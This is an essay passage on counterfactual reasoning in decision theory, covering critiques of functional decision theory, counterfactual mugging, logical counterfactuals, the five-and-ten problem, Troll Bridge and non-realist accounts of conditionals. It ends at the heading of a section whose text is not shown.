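William MacAskill brought the problem of implementation into decision theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, depends heavily on there being a fact about which other things compute the same function as the agent. As Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*, the theory recommends staying silent in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin, where causal decision theory recommends confessing. The agent supposes that its decision procedure returns "stay silent" and infers that the twin, who runs the same procedure, stays silent too.

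MacAskill denies that there is such a fact. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except for its minus signs. Wherever ours shows 12, the foreign one shows −12, and vice versa. If the foreigners use the minus sign as we do, their calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. If they use the sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. The foreign calculator is physically the same in either case, and MacAskill thinks that only our way of reading the outputs settles whether the two calculators run the same algorithm. The same would then be true of an agent and a predictor that simulates it. Functional decision theory would recommend taking one box or both in Newcomb's problem, depending on how we read the predictor's outputs.

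People who work on theories of this kind have tended to admit that it is an open problem which structures count as implementing a function. *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, which defends another approach, agrees that this is a deep question and does not claim to answer it. But it denies having introduced the problem, because an agent that follows functional decision theory would also have to recognise its own decision function wherever something else computes it. A commenter on *I want to review FDT are my criticisms legitimate* thinks a good decision theory should recognise when two algorithms are functionally equivalent, even if they work quite differently. That would make the agent's inner workings less important, but we would still have to say what the function is.

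Defenders have a better answer to the calculator example itself. Whatever the minus sign means, we can predict exactly what one calculator will display from what the other displays for the same sum. Likewise, an agent in Newcomb's problem needs to know how the predictor's output varies with its own choice and which output leads to the million, but not whether the predictor's "0" means one box or two. Renaming the outputs changes neither of the facts it needs, so the recommendation stays the same under any consistent interpretation of them.

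Putnam's mappings, by contrast, can be constructed only after seeing the whole history. Nobody could predict an agent's choice by looking at a rock, because constructing the mapping from the rock's states to choices requires already knowing the choice. An agent could reasonably ignore any mapping that it could not have written down in advance. This excludes the rock, but it relies on how two outputs vary together over a range of cases, most of which never happen. A realist will read that as a set of counterfactuals, while a non-realist can read it as a description of the agent's expectations before it decides. On the non-realist reading, whether the predictor runs "the same function" depends partly on what the agent believes.

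MacAskill's objection is also narrower than the problem of the two coin machines. We can remove the ambiguity in the calculators by agreeing on how to read a minus sign. But even after we agree on what counts as waiting, paying and refusing, we don't know what a machine that saw only heads would have done on tails.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Taylor conceded that Demski's point makes sense if the observation is itself a logical fact. Decision theorists study this case with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin toss. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the millionth decimal digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have handed over the $100 if the digit had been even. The digit is 1, so the agent's winnings depend on what it would have done in a situation that was never possible.

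Whether A(even) = pay is still an ordinary logical fact depends on how the agent learns the digit. In the simplest case, Omega tells it, and the program's input is the word "even" or "odd". A(even) = pay is then still an ordinary logical fact, because the program returns something on the input "even". Omega can find out what it returns by running a copy and telling the copy "even" when the digit is odd.

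But an agent's program might calculate the digit itself, compare the result with Omega's message, and refuse to pay if they differ. Given the message "even", this program finds that the digit is odd and refuses. A(even) = refuse is a logical fact about the program, but it describes how the agent treats a false report, and Omega wanted to know what the agent would do if the report were true.

The third kind of agent receives no message and works everything out for itself:

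    if millionth_digit_of_pi() is odd: return "wait"
    else: return "pay"

This program has no input, so as a function it is the constant "wait". If we change "pay" to "refuse" in the second line, we get a different program with the same function. The function representation can't express this difference, although it seems to be just the one Omega cares about. To say that the first program would have paid if the digit had been even, we have to suppose that a fixed calculation gives a result it does not give, which is the logical counterfactual that Taylor wanted to avoid. A good compiler might even evaluate such a condition in advance and delete the line that can never apply, making the two programs the same machine code. No compiler could delete the line for tails in the coin example, because it can't determine in advance that the coin will land heads.

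One might treat the digit as an input by cutting the program just after it calculates the digit and asking what the rest does with an even one. The question is then about an ordinary function again. This works here because the calculation has its own name and sits in one place. Another program could reach the same result without any single step producing the digit, so there would be no obvious place to cut. Cutting the program also doesn't settle what else to change. If the millionth digit of pi is even, then either pi is a different number or the usual methods for calculating its digits are wrong, and both contradict things the agent can prove. Taylor's post criticises logical counterfactuals in general for this reason, arguing that one can reason about an incoherent world only so far before reaching a contradiction.

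The prior is also harder to choose. If Omega swaps the roles and asks for the $100 when the digit is odd, the agent has to decide whether to pay. An agent that gives odd and even a probability of 0.5 each favours paying, as with the coin, while one that has calculated the digit expects only to lose $100. With the coin, the updateless agent could go back to its beliefs from before the toss. The millionth digit of pi was always odd, so the agent can only go back to its beliefs from before it worked out the digit, and a faster agent would have held those beliefs for less time or not at all. Few people would want to pay $100 over the first decimal digit of pi, which they have known since school, but it is hard to say why the millionth should be different in principle.

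An agent could keep making decisions as if it still had its early ignorance of mathematics, as an updateless agent does with the coin. Demski doubted in the same comments that this would work. He argued that if an agent ignores what it has learned by reasoning, there is no reason to expect it to have good beliefs about how its source code is connected to its behaviour, because finding such connections takes reasoning. Taylor replied that the agents she had in mind would be updateless about observations but updateful about logic. Such an agent pays when a coin lands tails, but refuses to pay over the digit of pi once it has calculated it. Demski both liked and disliked this. He said nobody had found a way to treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike, apart from being updateful about everything, but it still felt wrong to him that they should be so different.

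## What do non-realists say about unobserved cases?

Under Taylor's strict non-realism, there are facts only about the actual sequence of observations and actions. An agent that is still unsure what it will do uses material conditionals to work out what must follow from each action, then takes the action that guarantees the highest expected utility.

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It believes "if I take the $5, I get $5" and "if I take the $10, I get $10", so it takes the $10. Afterwards, "if I took the $5, I got $5" is still true, but so is "if I took the $5, I got a million dollars", because the agent did not take the $5. Taylor calls the agent's original conditionals ephemeral because they are no better than any others once it has acted.

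They can also become useless to some people sooner than to others. An onlooker with a faster computer and a copy of the agent's source code might know what the agent will do while the agent is still deciding. Suppose the onlooker works out that the agent will take the $5 and wants to call this a mistake. "If it takes the $10, it gets $10" is true for the onlooker, but so is "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". Taylor considered this relativism the main problem with non-realism, because it makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another's action was good. By the time she wrote the post, she had come to prefer a view on which an agent's source code depends on its policy.

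One commenter replied that the relativism isn't serious, since the agent that knows more is more right. That is true of most disagreements about facts, but here the onlooker, who knows more, has fewer useful conditionals than the agent, and someone who knew everything would have none. A non-realist could instead judge the choice by what the agent believed when it chose, as Bonanno does for players in games. This can show that an agent acted foolishly given its beliefs, but not that it was wrong about an option it rejected.

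### Two Omegas

In counterfactual mugging, suppose the coin has landed heads and the agent is waiting to hear whether it will get the $10,000. According to Demski, a non-realist should say that there is a fact about how Omega computes what the agent would have done on tails, but no correct way for Omega to compute it.

We can test this with an agent that has $90 and has bet a bystander $20 that the coin will land heads. On tails, its program pays Omega the $100 if it has the money and refuses otherwise. The coin lands heads, so the agent now has $110. Two Omegas could simulate it differently:

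- The first copies the agent as it is now and tells the copy that the coin landed tails. The copy has $110, so it pays.
- The second reruns the whole scene from just before the toss, but makes the coin land tails. The copy loses its bet and has only $70, so it refuses.

The first Omega hands over $10,000 and the second hands over nothing. A realist will probably say that the second is right, because losing the bet is part of what would have happened if the coin had landed tails. A non-realist says that the two Omegas ran different computations and neither made a mistake. On this view, the rule "Omega pays if the agent would have paid" is incomplete until someone says which computation it refers to.

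The non-realist can still calculate the value of a policy by replacing "the agent would have paid" with "Omega's simulation pays". The details of the simulation can then affect which policy is best. Suppose one Omega simulates the agent once, while another simulates it 1,000 times and goes by the majority. An agent that always pays on tails can expect $4,950 from either. An agent that pays on tails 60% of the time can expect $2,970 from the first Omega but about $4,970 from the second, because it is almost certain to pay in most of the 1,000 simulations. A realist also needs to know how the simulation works, since the money depends on what Omega computes.

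Non-realists have a harder time explaining what makes Omega reliable. Taylor addressed this problem in an earlier post on how an agent could decide using only beliefs that experience might refute. Omega asks for money on tails and pays on heads, and the two never happen in the same run, so nothing the agent sees on heads could show that Omega was wrong about tails. In her solution, Omega makes its prediction before it tosses the coin. On tails, the agent's choice can confirm or refute the prediction. On heads, Omega pays according to the same prediction, and the agent only needs to believe that Omega made it. This seems a good substitute for a counterfactual fact, because if Omega doesn't know how the coin will land, it can't predict less carefully in the runs where nobody will be able to check.

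### Why Taylor's agent refuses to pay

Taylor's method does well in some problems that are hard for causal decision theory. Suppose an agent faces a twin that runs the same program on the same inputs. The agent gets 10 if the twin cooperates, plus 1 if the agent itself defects. It knows that both must do the same thing, so it believes "if I cooperate, my twin cooperates" and "if I defect, my twin defects". So cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 1. Similar reasoning leads the agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem with an opaque box. The agent never has to imagine its program returning something other than what it does return.

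In counterfactual mugging, however, Taylor's agent is updateful, so it refuses to pay once the coin lands tails. If it had chosen before the toss, it would have decided to pay, because it would have expected Omega's prediction to match its choice. The agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that after the toss it does what it would earlier have wanted itself not to do.

Taylor therefore thought that non-realism leads most naturally to timeless decision theory, an earlier theory by Yudkowsky. An agent following this theory treats its choice as determining what its computation returns wherever that computation runs, so it cooperates with its twin. But it is updateful too, so it refuses to pay Omega. Taylor suspected that the solution was to drop the assumption that an agent has a single lifetime of observations and actions in sequence, but she had not worked this out.

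The method also does badly in a problem called XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. A reliable predictor knows whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost the agent $1,000,000. The predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 in just two cases: if there are no termites and the agent will pay, or if there are termites and the agent will not pay. An agent that gets the letter can infer "if I pay, there are no termites", and Taylor confirmed to a commenter that an agent using her method pays. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. Agents that refuse have termites just as often as agents that pay, and they keep their $1,000. A material conditional can be true whether the action brings about the outcome or is only evidence for it.

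### Five and ten

The seemingly easy choice between the two bills becomes a problem when the agent can prove things about its own program. Benson-Tilsen (2014) discusses a model by Vladimir Slepnev in which an agent looks for proofs of statements like "if the agent takes action a, its utility is u". The agent uses a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers). The "if" is a material conditional.

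Suppose this agent becomes sure that it will take the $5. It can then validly infer "if I take the $10, I get nothing", because it won't take the $10. Since $5 is better than nothing, it takes the $5 and leaves the $10, even though all its beliefs are true and it has made no logical error. Decision theorists call a conditional like the one about the $10 a spurious counterfactual.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how the agent could become sure of this, and credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. The post describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and takes the action that is best according to the proof. To adapt this to the two bills, let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". A malicious helper looks for a proof of S and gives the agent the first one it finds.

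1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The helper finds it, and the agent checks it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if there is a proof of S, S is true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if there is a proof of S, then S".
4. By Löb's theorem, any such system that proves "if there is a proof of S, then S" also proves S.

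The helper therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* objects that a similar argument reasons backwards, from the agent's action to the proof search that caused it. Such reasoning is logically valid, but it isn't what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent acted differently. In a causal diagram, we can avoid reasoning backwards by cutting the links between an event and its causes before supposing that the event happens. The post's example shows that logic does not yet have a good equivalent for this step.

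A realist can say that "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true as a material conditional but false as a counterfactual. In a related point to Taylor, Chris Leong, who has written several posts about counterfactuals, blamed the problem on using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual one. But a strict non-realist has no counterfactual "if" to use instead.

One remedy is called playing chicken with the universe. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. As long as the formal system proves only truths, no such proof can exist, since the agent would make the proof's conclusion false by taking the action. This also rules out a proof of S, because S and the fact that the $10 bill is worth $10 together imply that the agent doesn't take it. According to *New report* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research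 Institute's announcement of Benson-Tilsen's paper, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs.

Taylor thought that non-realists probably need a rule of this kind, although she accepted that a problem called Troll Bridge causes trouble for it. The rule fits non-realism because, for a non-realist, an agent's alternatives exist only while the agent is unsure what it will do, and the rule keeps the agent unsure until it has compared them.

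Using probabilities instead of proofs does not remove the difficulty. As Taylor pointed out, an agent that is certain it will take the $5 has no defined expected value for taking the $10. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) holds that decision theories must leave out events the agent thinks are impossible. It calls this requirement austerity and argues that it is a problem for theories in the style of Leonard Savage, who represented an act as a function from every possible state of the world to an outcome. By this standard, an agent that is certain it will take the $5 shouldn't evaluate taking the $10 at all.

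### Conditionals without truth values

Adams and Dorothy Edgington offer non-realists a better account of conditionals, on which they are more or less acceptable but not true or false. The view comes from Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that people arguing about "if p, will q?" add p hypothetically to what they know and then argue about q. Edgington's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a person making a conditional judgement supposes one proposition and judges another on that supposition, but the two don't combine into a third proposition that could be true. The conditional is acceptable to the degree that the second proposition is probable given the first.

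For example, suppose Edgington is 90% certain that Sue won't be offered a job, and thinks there is a 10% chance that Sue will decline if offered it. The material conditional "Sue is offered the job → she declines" then has a probability of 91%, because it is true if there is no offer. But "If Sue is offered the job, she will decline" is only 10% acceptable, and 10% is clearly the better result.

Lewis's triviality result is one reason to think that no proposition has these probabilities, and Edgington gives a simpler one. In the coin example, suppose someone is certain only that the agent does not both see tails and refuse. They should be certain that if the agent sees tails, it pays. Someone else, who thinks tails very unlikely, can still think it improbable that if the agent sees tails, it pays. A proposition that is always true on heads would have to be probable for the second person,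 because they think heads is probable. If the proposition can be false on heads, the first person need not be certain of it, because they have ruled out only "tails and refuse".

Adams also showed how to reason with conditionals that have no truth values. He used conditional probabilities for them in place of probabilities of truth. He defined a statement's improbability as one minus its probability, and counted an argument as valid if the improbability of its conclusion can never exceed the total improbability of its premises. For example, someone who is 99% sure of each of two premises can be at least 98% sure of anything that validly follows from them.

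By this standard, the inference in the five-and-ten problem is invalid. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it will take the $5, and certain that the other bill is worth $10. The material conditional "I take the $10 → I get nothing" is 99% probable, but on Adams's view, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is not acceptable at all. An agent that reasons this way can be nearly sure that it will take the $5 and still see that the $10 is better. It has trouble only if it becomes certain of what it will do, because Adams's definition requires a conditional's antecedent to have nonzero probability.

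Edgington accepts this limit for indicatives, since she thinks people have no use for them once they have ruled out the condition. But people still use the counterfactual then. In one of her examples, someone says "if you go in you will get hurt", the roof collapses while the other person is still outside, and the speaker then says "if you had gone in you would have got hurt". She leaves counterfactuals out of the entry, so a non-realist needs something more to explain what this second remark expresses.

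### Bradley's expert

*Probabilities of Counterfactuals* (Bradley 2021) extends the suppositional view to counterfactuals. In its main example, an investor named Jim almost always makes money, and an observer thinks the market for ostrich futures is a bubble. The observer can accept both "if Jim invests in ostrich futures, he will make a lot of money" and "if Jim were to invest in ostrich futures, he would lose money". For the first, the observer treats the investment as evidence that Jim knows something about the market. For the second, the observer supposes that Jim invests but keeps their own beliefs about the market fixed.

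Skyrms's rule would assign a number to the second kind of conditional based on the chances just before the condition was settled. Bradley rejects this because of Morgenbesser's coin. Suppose someone declines to bet on heads, and a fair, indeterministic coin then lands heads. It seems certain that they would have won if they had bet, but the earlier chance was only 0.5. Edgington has shown that if we dismiss this intuition as mistaken, someone who wins a lottery with 10,000 tickets after rubbing a rabbit's foot could say that they would almost certainly have lost if they hadn't rubbed it.

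Bradley's answer uses an imaginary Expert who reasons perfectly and who, at any time, knows everything that it is physically possible to know by then. This includes most facts about the past. It does not include laws of nature or counterfactuals, which the Expert has to infer. A person's degree of belief in "if A had been the case, C would have been" should be the conditional probability they expect the Expert to have:

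Pr(if A had been, C would have been) = Σ Pr(the Expert's probabilities are π) × π(C | A),

where the sum runs over all the probability functions π that the Expert might have. In Morgenbesser's case, the Expert knows that the coin landed heads, so the probability of winning given a bet on heads is 1.

Suppose Omega's coin has landed heads and we are 60% sure that the agent runs the program that pays on tails. The Expert knows which program the agent runs, so the Expert's probability for paying given tails is either 1 or 0. Ours should be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. For the agent that would have tossed a second coin on tails, even the Expert can only assign 0.5. If a bystander had already tossed the second coin and the agent's program would only have looked at it, the Expert would know how it landed and would assign 1 or 0.

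The Expert already knows that the first coin landed heads, so these conditional probabilities can't come from the ratio formula. Bradley says that other definitions allow them, and that the Expert can easily work out their values in his examples. For instance, ostrich futures perform the same whether or not Jim invests. But an agent's action depends on what it observes, so the Expert needs something that connects the two, such as the agent's program and the physics of the machine that runs it. The Expert would know about the coin machine's loose wire and expect the machine to refuse, whatever its program returns.

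### Does the expert bring back a fact?

Bradley calls the Expert's probabilities objective only in the sense that other people should aim to match them. But that may be enough to worry a non-realist. After the coin lands heads, two people might disagree about whether the agent would have paid, and we can use the Expert's probability to show that one of them is wrong. The claim "The Expert's probability for paying, given tails, is 1" can be true or false even though the agent never saw tails, so it passes the independence test.

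If the agent is deterministic, the Expert's probability is always 1 or 0, so it is hard to see what realism adds to Bradley's theory apart from the word "true". The two views differ more clearly for the agent that would have tossed its own second coin. A realist who follows Stalnaker says that either it would have paid or it would have refused. On the suppositional view, 0.5 is the best possible answer and there is nothing further to know.

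A non-realist could object that the Expert doesn't exist, so the Expert's probability is just what such a person would believe, which is another counterfactual. This doesn't seem a serious problem, because an argument can be valid even if nobody considers it, and evidence might likewise support a certain degree of belief even if nobody holds it.

A more serious question is whether the evidence supports exactly one value. Bradley leaves open what the Expert should infer from what she knows. Suppose two perfect reasoners could have the same evidence, including that the coin landed heads, and still give different probabilities to paying given tails. Then there would be no single correct value, and we would have no reason to call either answer better. If the evidence supports just one value, there is an objectively right degree of belief about an observation the agent never made. The non-realist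 then avoids saying that a counterfactual is true, but accepts much of what a realist wanted from that claim. Bradley can accept this, since he thinks the suppositional theory is compatible with conditionals having truth conditions.

### Counterfactuals and social convention

Leong asks how people decide which counterfactuals to accept. In *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*, he argues that the wording of a decision problem often leaves it unclear whether a statement describes only the actual world or also the alternatives. He compares "Omega is a perfect predictor" with "you find out from an infallible source that Omega will predict your choice correctly". Readers will usually take the first to mean that Omega would be right whatever you chose, but the second might mean only that Omega is right about the choice you actually make.

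This can change the best choice in Newcomb's problem. Suppose you in fact take only the opaque box and get $1,000,000. On the first reading, you would have got $1,000 if you had taken both boxes, because Omega would have predicted it. On the second reading, Omega might still have predicted that you would take one box, and then you would have got $1,001,000. Leong thinks that "the first box always contains $1,000" seems to cover the alternatives, while "the first box contains $1,000" is ambiguous. People usually expect the rules of a game to stay the same whatever a player does, so calling something a rule suggests that it covers the alternatives.

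The two Omegas are another example. Most people would expect Omega to rerun the bet along with the toss, and would complain if it didn't. Leong thinks this expectation is part of what makes the second simulation the right one. He has said that the strength of the physical connections between things also matters, and that conventions settle which of several properties a counterfactual must have before people accept it as valid.

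Leong asked Taylor whether this made him a non-realist. She replied that convention largely determines what any word means, so the important question is whether this convention gives counterfactuals truth conditions. The view is realist if it does and non-realist otherwise. On the non-realist view, saying "the agent would have paid" might be more like expressing an attitude than stating a fact.

Taylor's reply seems right. The length of a metre is a convention, but a table's length in metres is still a fact. If the convention is to rerun everything from the toss onwards, it is true that the agent with the side bet would have refused, and the first Omega was wrong. But conventions may not cover every case. Leong thinks that there are several reasonable definitions of a counterfactual, and nobody may have chosen between them for an agent that meets an unusual predictor. There might then be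 a fact for each definition, but no single fact about what the agent would have done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Quine concluded from hard examples that a systematic analysis of counterfactuals may be impossible.

*Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* uses convention differently, arguing that a counterfactual with a logically impossible condition is vacuous unless the condition makes us reinterpret words such as "not" and "or" according to a different logic. Once reinterpreted, the condition describes something coherent. If the same is true of arithmetic, "the agent would have paid if the millionth digit of pi had been even" is non-vacuous only if some of its words change their meaning. Omega would then need to tell the agent which new meaning to use.

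Leong also thinks it is difficult to justify any of these conventions without already relying on counterfactuals. The obvious defence of a convention is that agents who use it do well in a wide range of situations, but this involves comparing how agents would do if they used different conventions. He concluded that we can only understand counterfactuals from within our practice of using them.

The winning entry, *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, argues that people invented counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and real causes determine how well each of them does. This process favours organisms that reason causally, and compares only organisms that actually exist. A non-realist can therefore use it to explain why some ways of imagining alternatives work better than others. However, this comparison can only show how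 well a kind of agent does across many actual cases, not what a particular agent would have done on tails in the run where its coin landed heads.

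## Are there positions between realism and non-realism?

Strict non-realism can't keep conditionals about rejected actions useful. Taylor and Demski have each proposed a way to do this without supposing that a fixed program returns something it doesn't. On Taylor's proposal, an agent that had acted differently would have been running a different program. Demski treats counterfactuals as beliefs that must satisfy a few rules, much as probabilities do.

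### A robot that reads its own code

Taylor imagines a robot that learns it runs a particular program, Alpha. The robot then chooses between two actions, X and Y, and takes X. Later it runs Alpha on everything it had observed before the choice, and Alpha returns X. But while it was choosing, the robot thought it could take Y. If it could have taken Y, there should be a possible world where it does, and where Alpha returns Y on the same observations. Logic determines Alpha's output on those observations, so there is no such world.

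Taylor thinks the robot has misdescribed the alternative. To take Y, it would need a different policy, and one program can't implement two policies. So it would have been running some other program, say Beta, and would have seen Beta when it read its own code. This alternative contains no contradiction.

The mistake is easy to make because we normally assume that what an agent has seen so far depends only on what it has done so far. In Taylor's view, which she calls policy-dependent source code, what the robot reads depends on its whole policy, including entries it hasn't used yet. Suppose Beta returns Y on reading "Alpha" but X on reading "Beta". A robot that runs Beta reads "Beta" and takes X, so changing the entry for "Alpha" produces a world where the robot never uses that entry. Similarly, whether the agent sees a million dollars in the transparent box depends on what it would do if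 it saw the money. Taylor agreed with a commenter that learning one's source code is much like learning what Omega's prediction is based on.

An agent with this view has to compare whole policies, so it is updateless and pays Omega when the coin lands tails. The view also addresses the relativism that bothered Taylor about non-realism, because an onlooker who already knows what the agent will do can still ask what would have happened if it had run another program. Taylor thinks the agent no longer needs to play chicken with the universe. A proof that it will take the $5 has to rely on what Alpha returns, and the agent supposes that it isn't running Alpha when it considers taking the $10.

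This is how Taylor can be a non-realist about logical counterfactuals and a realist about some others. "Alpha returns Y" contradicts something anyone can prove, whereas "This robot runs Beta" is false but would have been true if the programmers had written something else.

On this view, A(obs) remains a variable even after the coin has landed, because the agent might have had either the program that pays or the one that refuses. But the view doesn't help with the agent that works out the millionth digit of pi for itself, since no change of program would make the digit even.

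### Which program would it have been?

Many programs take Y, and Taylor's view doesn't determine which one the robot would have been running. A commenter thought this brought back the problem of judging other agents' choices, since there might be no single answer about what would have happened. Taylor agreed that the alternative program is underdetermined. She said this makes no difference in most decision problems, and that in others we can assume a family of programs, but she accepted it is still a theoretical problem.

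The agent with a twin gets 10 if the twin cooperates, plus 1 if the agent itself defects. If both cooperate, what the agent would have got by defecting depends on why its program would have been different. If a copying error had changed the program in one machine, the twin would still have cooperated and the agent would have got 11. If the factory had loaded a different program into the whole batch, the twin would have defected too and the agent would have got 1. Cooperating is the better choice only in the second case.

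Another commenter suggested always using the program that is identical to Alpha except that it returns Y in this one situation. This follows Pearl's method of changing one variable in a causal model and leaving the rest alone. Taylor accepted it as one version of her view, in which the code changes as little as possible. But she said elsewhere in the discussion that inserting a special case into the code can be a "stupid" way to construct the alternative, and that it might do badly on some decision problems.

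Demski suspected that the proposal only moves the contradictions further back. The programmers who wrote Alpha had reasons for writing it, so a world where they did everything the same but produced Beta could be just as incoherent. Taylor replied that the programmers would have done something different too. If we follow the causes back far enough, we reach a difference in the initial conditions, the laws of physics, a random event, or the agent's own place in the world. She hadn't worked this out in detail, but she saw no contradiction in it, whereas logical counterfactuals are contradictory from the start. The drawback is that choosing between two ordinary actions has implications for the distant past.

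### Left or right

Demski mainly worried that an agent might learn the wrong things from these alternative worlds. Suppose an agent has often chosen between going left and right, and left has always given a reward of 10. Its program goes left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world where its program goes right despite everything it has learned. Such a program might be most likely in a world very different from ours, where choices like this rarely come up and going right usually gives a high reward.

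For example, suppose going right would in fact yield 5. But in the worlds where the agent's program goes right, going right yields 100 in a fifth of them and 5 in the rest. The agent then values going right at 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 24. Since that is more than 10, the agent goes right and gets 5.

Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals have a similar problem. If a program is known to choose whatever maximises its reward, there are three ways to explain its going right: right really is the best choice, the program has some other goal, or it doesn't maximise anything. A logical counterfactual keeps the program fixed and so requires the first explanation, which Taylor thought was the strangest. An agent that decides to go right on its hundredth turn should instead expect to find out that it isn't a pure maximiser.

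Demski thought this missed his point, and described a series of "exception-selves". The Nth goes right once it has played at least N turns and gone right at most 1/N of the time. Suppose the worlds that produce such programs vary a lot, and a tenth of them offer rewards far above anything in the real world. Then one of the first ten or so exception-selves will probably live in a world with such rewards. Whenever the agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, it can go right and match that self, while going left would prove that it is someone with smaller rewards. It therefore never learns to go left consistently, although left is always better. Demski admitted that he was guessing at how such an agent would reason.

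The agent here treats its choice as evidence about which world it is in, like the agent that pays in XOR blackmail. Taylor expected her view to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory because in both, an agent learns from its choices what sort of agent it is. By the end of the discussion Demski had come to find the view more plausible, but he still thought it would fail in cases like this one. His objection is strong if the agent consults whichever worlds are most likely to contain the alternative program, and weaker if the agent changes one line of its code and keeps everything else the same. In the second case, though, Taylor needs a reason to prefer the smallest change to the most probable one.

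### Taking a bill in linear logic

Taylor later modelled the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill in linear logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) explains that this logic treats formulas as resources. Ordinary logic lets us use a premise as often as we like, but in linear logic using a premise normally uses it up, just as you can't spend the same dollar on both a candy bar and gum.

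The agent begins with a single resource, Start, and two rules. Both rules turn Start into the end of the problem plus a payout, which is $5 under one rule and $10 under the other. The agent can derive either result but not both, because it has only one Start. The logic therefore doesn't contain both a fact about what happens if the agent takes the $5 and a fact about what happens if it takes the $10. Taylor interprets the logic as describing the world, which contains only one outcome, and interprets the freedom of whoever constructs the proof to use either rule as part of the agent's map of the world.

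Further rules connect the agent's action to its program. Once the agent has taken the $10, it can infer that its program returns "ten". It can't use these rules before acting, so it can't discover too early which bill it will take.

This work made Taylor less worried about non-realism and more worried about policy-dependent source code, which needs a collection of deterministic universes, while non-realism needs only one. She moved back towards non-realism but said she still wasn't confident. A commenter couldn't see what linear logic added, since its answer to spurious proofs was much the same as earlier ones. Taylor replied that the agent no longer has to search through infinitely many proofs, that the method handles decisions with several steps more elegantly, and that each step has a natural motivation.

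Once the coin has landed heads, the model has no obvious way to represent A(tails), because a rule for tails would need to use up a tails state and the agent never has one. The model allows several possible actions while the agent is deciding, but it doesn't represent what the agent would have done on an observation it didn't make.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's alternative grew out of a problem that affects many kinds of agents. *Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Demski's collaborator Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. The agent gets +10 if it crosses safely, −10 if the bridge blows up, and 0 if it wades through the stream.

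In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic. It looks for proofs of statements like "if I cross, I get +10", then takes the action with the best payoff it can prove. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Most mathematicians are confident that it is consistent, so crossing should be safe. But the agent can prove that crossing would be a disaster:

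1. Suppose the agent crosses, and suppose there is a proof that crossing gives −10.
2. The agent's program crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing gives +10 or 0.
3. There are then proofs of two different payoffs for crossing. Arithmetic can also verify that the agent's program crosses, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if there is a proof that crossing gives −10, crossing does give −10. The agent's formal system can prove this too.
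6. By Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble with the two bills, the system then proves that crossing gives −10.

The agent can also prove that staying off the bridge gives 0, so it doesn't cross. That decision is reasonable enough. A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs could never have shown that the bridge was safe. But the agent seems wrong to be certain that the bridge would have blown up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

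The decision also looks wrong in a second version, where the agent uses probabilities and chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking that action. It assigns probability 1 to anything it can prove. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it ever assigns crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for that reason. If there is a proof that crossing gives −10, the agent prefers not to cross. It would then cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again gives a proof that crossing gives −10.

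The agent is therefore certain of the explosion, however unlikely it thought this was at first. If the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001 instead of 10, the agent should cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure of being blown up, but it would still refuse.

Both weaker representations lead to this result. The proof directly establishes the material conditional "the agent crosses → it gets −10". It also makes the probability of crossing and getting anything other than −10 zero, so P(−10 | cross) is 1 by the ratio formula.

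Experience of safe crossings doesn't necessarily help. *Troll Bridge* describes an agent based on logical induction, a method that sets probabilities through a market of simulated traders and can learn about mathematics as well as experience. Such an agent might cross safely many times, collecting +10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. Making it sometimes cross at random doesn't help either, because the troll counts random exploration as a dumb reason to cross.

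One commenter found the agent's reasoning sane, summarising it as "if I cross, I must have proved that I'm consistent, which means I'm inconsistent". The post's author replied by comparing the agent to a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only bad players sacrifice their queen, that a bad player would botch the next three moves, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. After some discussion, the author conceded that it can make sense to expect further mistakes after a move that looks bad for independent reasons. The reasoning is circular only if the move looks bad because of the expected mistakes. The agent that relies on proofs may therefore have a defence, since it could never show that crossing was safe. The agent that uses probabilities could have crossed as a calculated risk, and its only reason not to is the circular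 one.

### Counterfactuals as coherent beliefs

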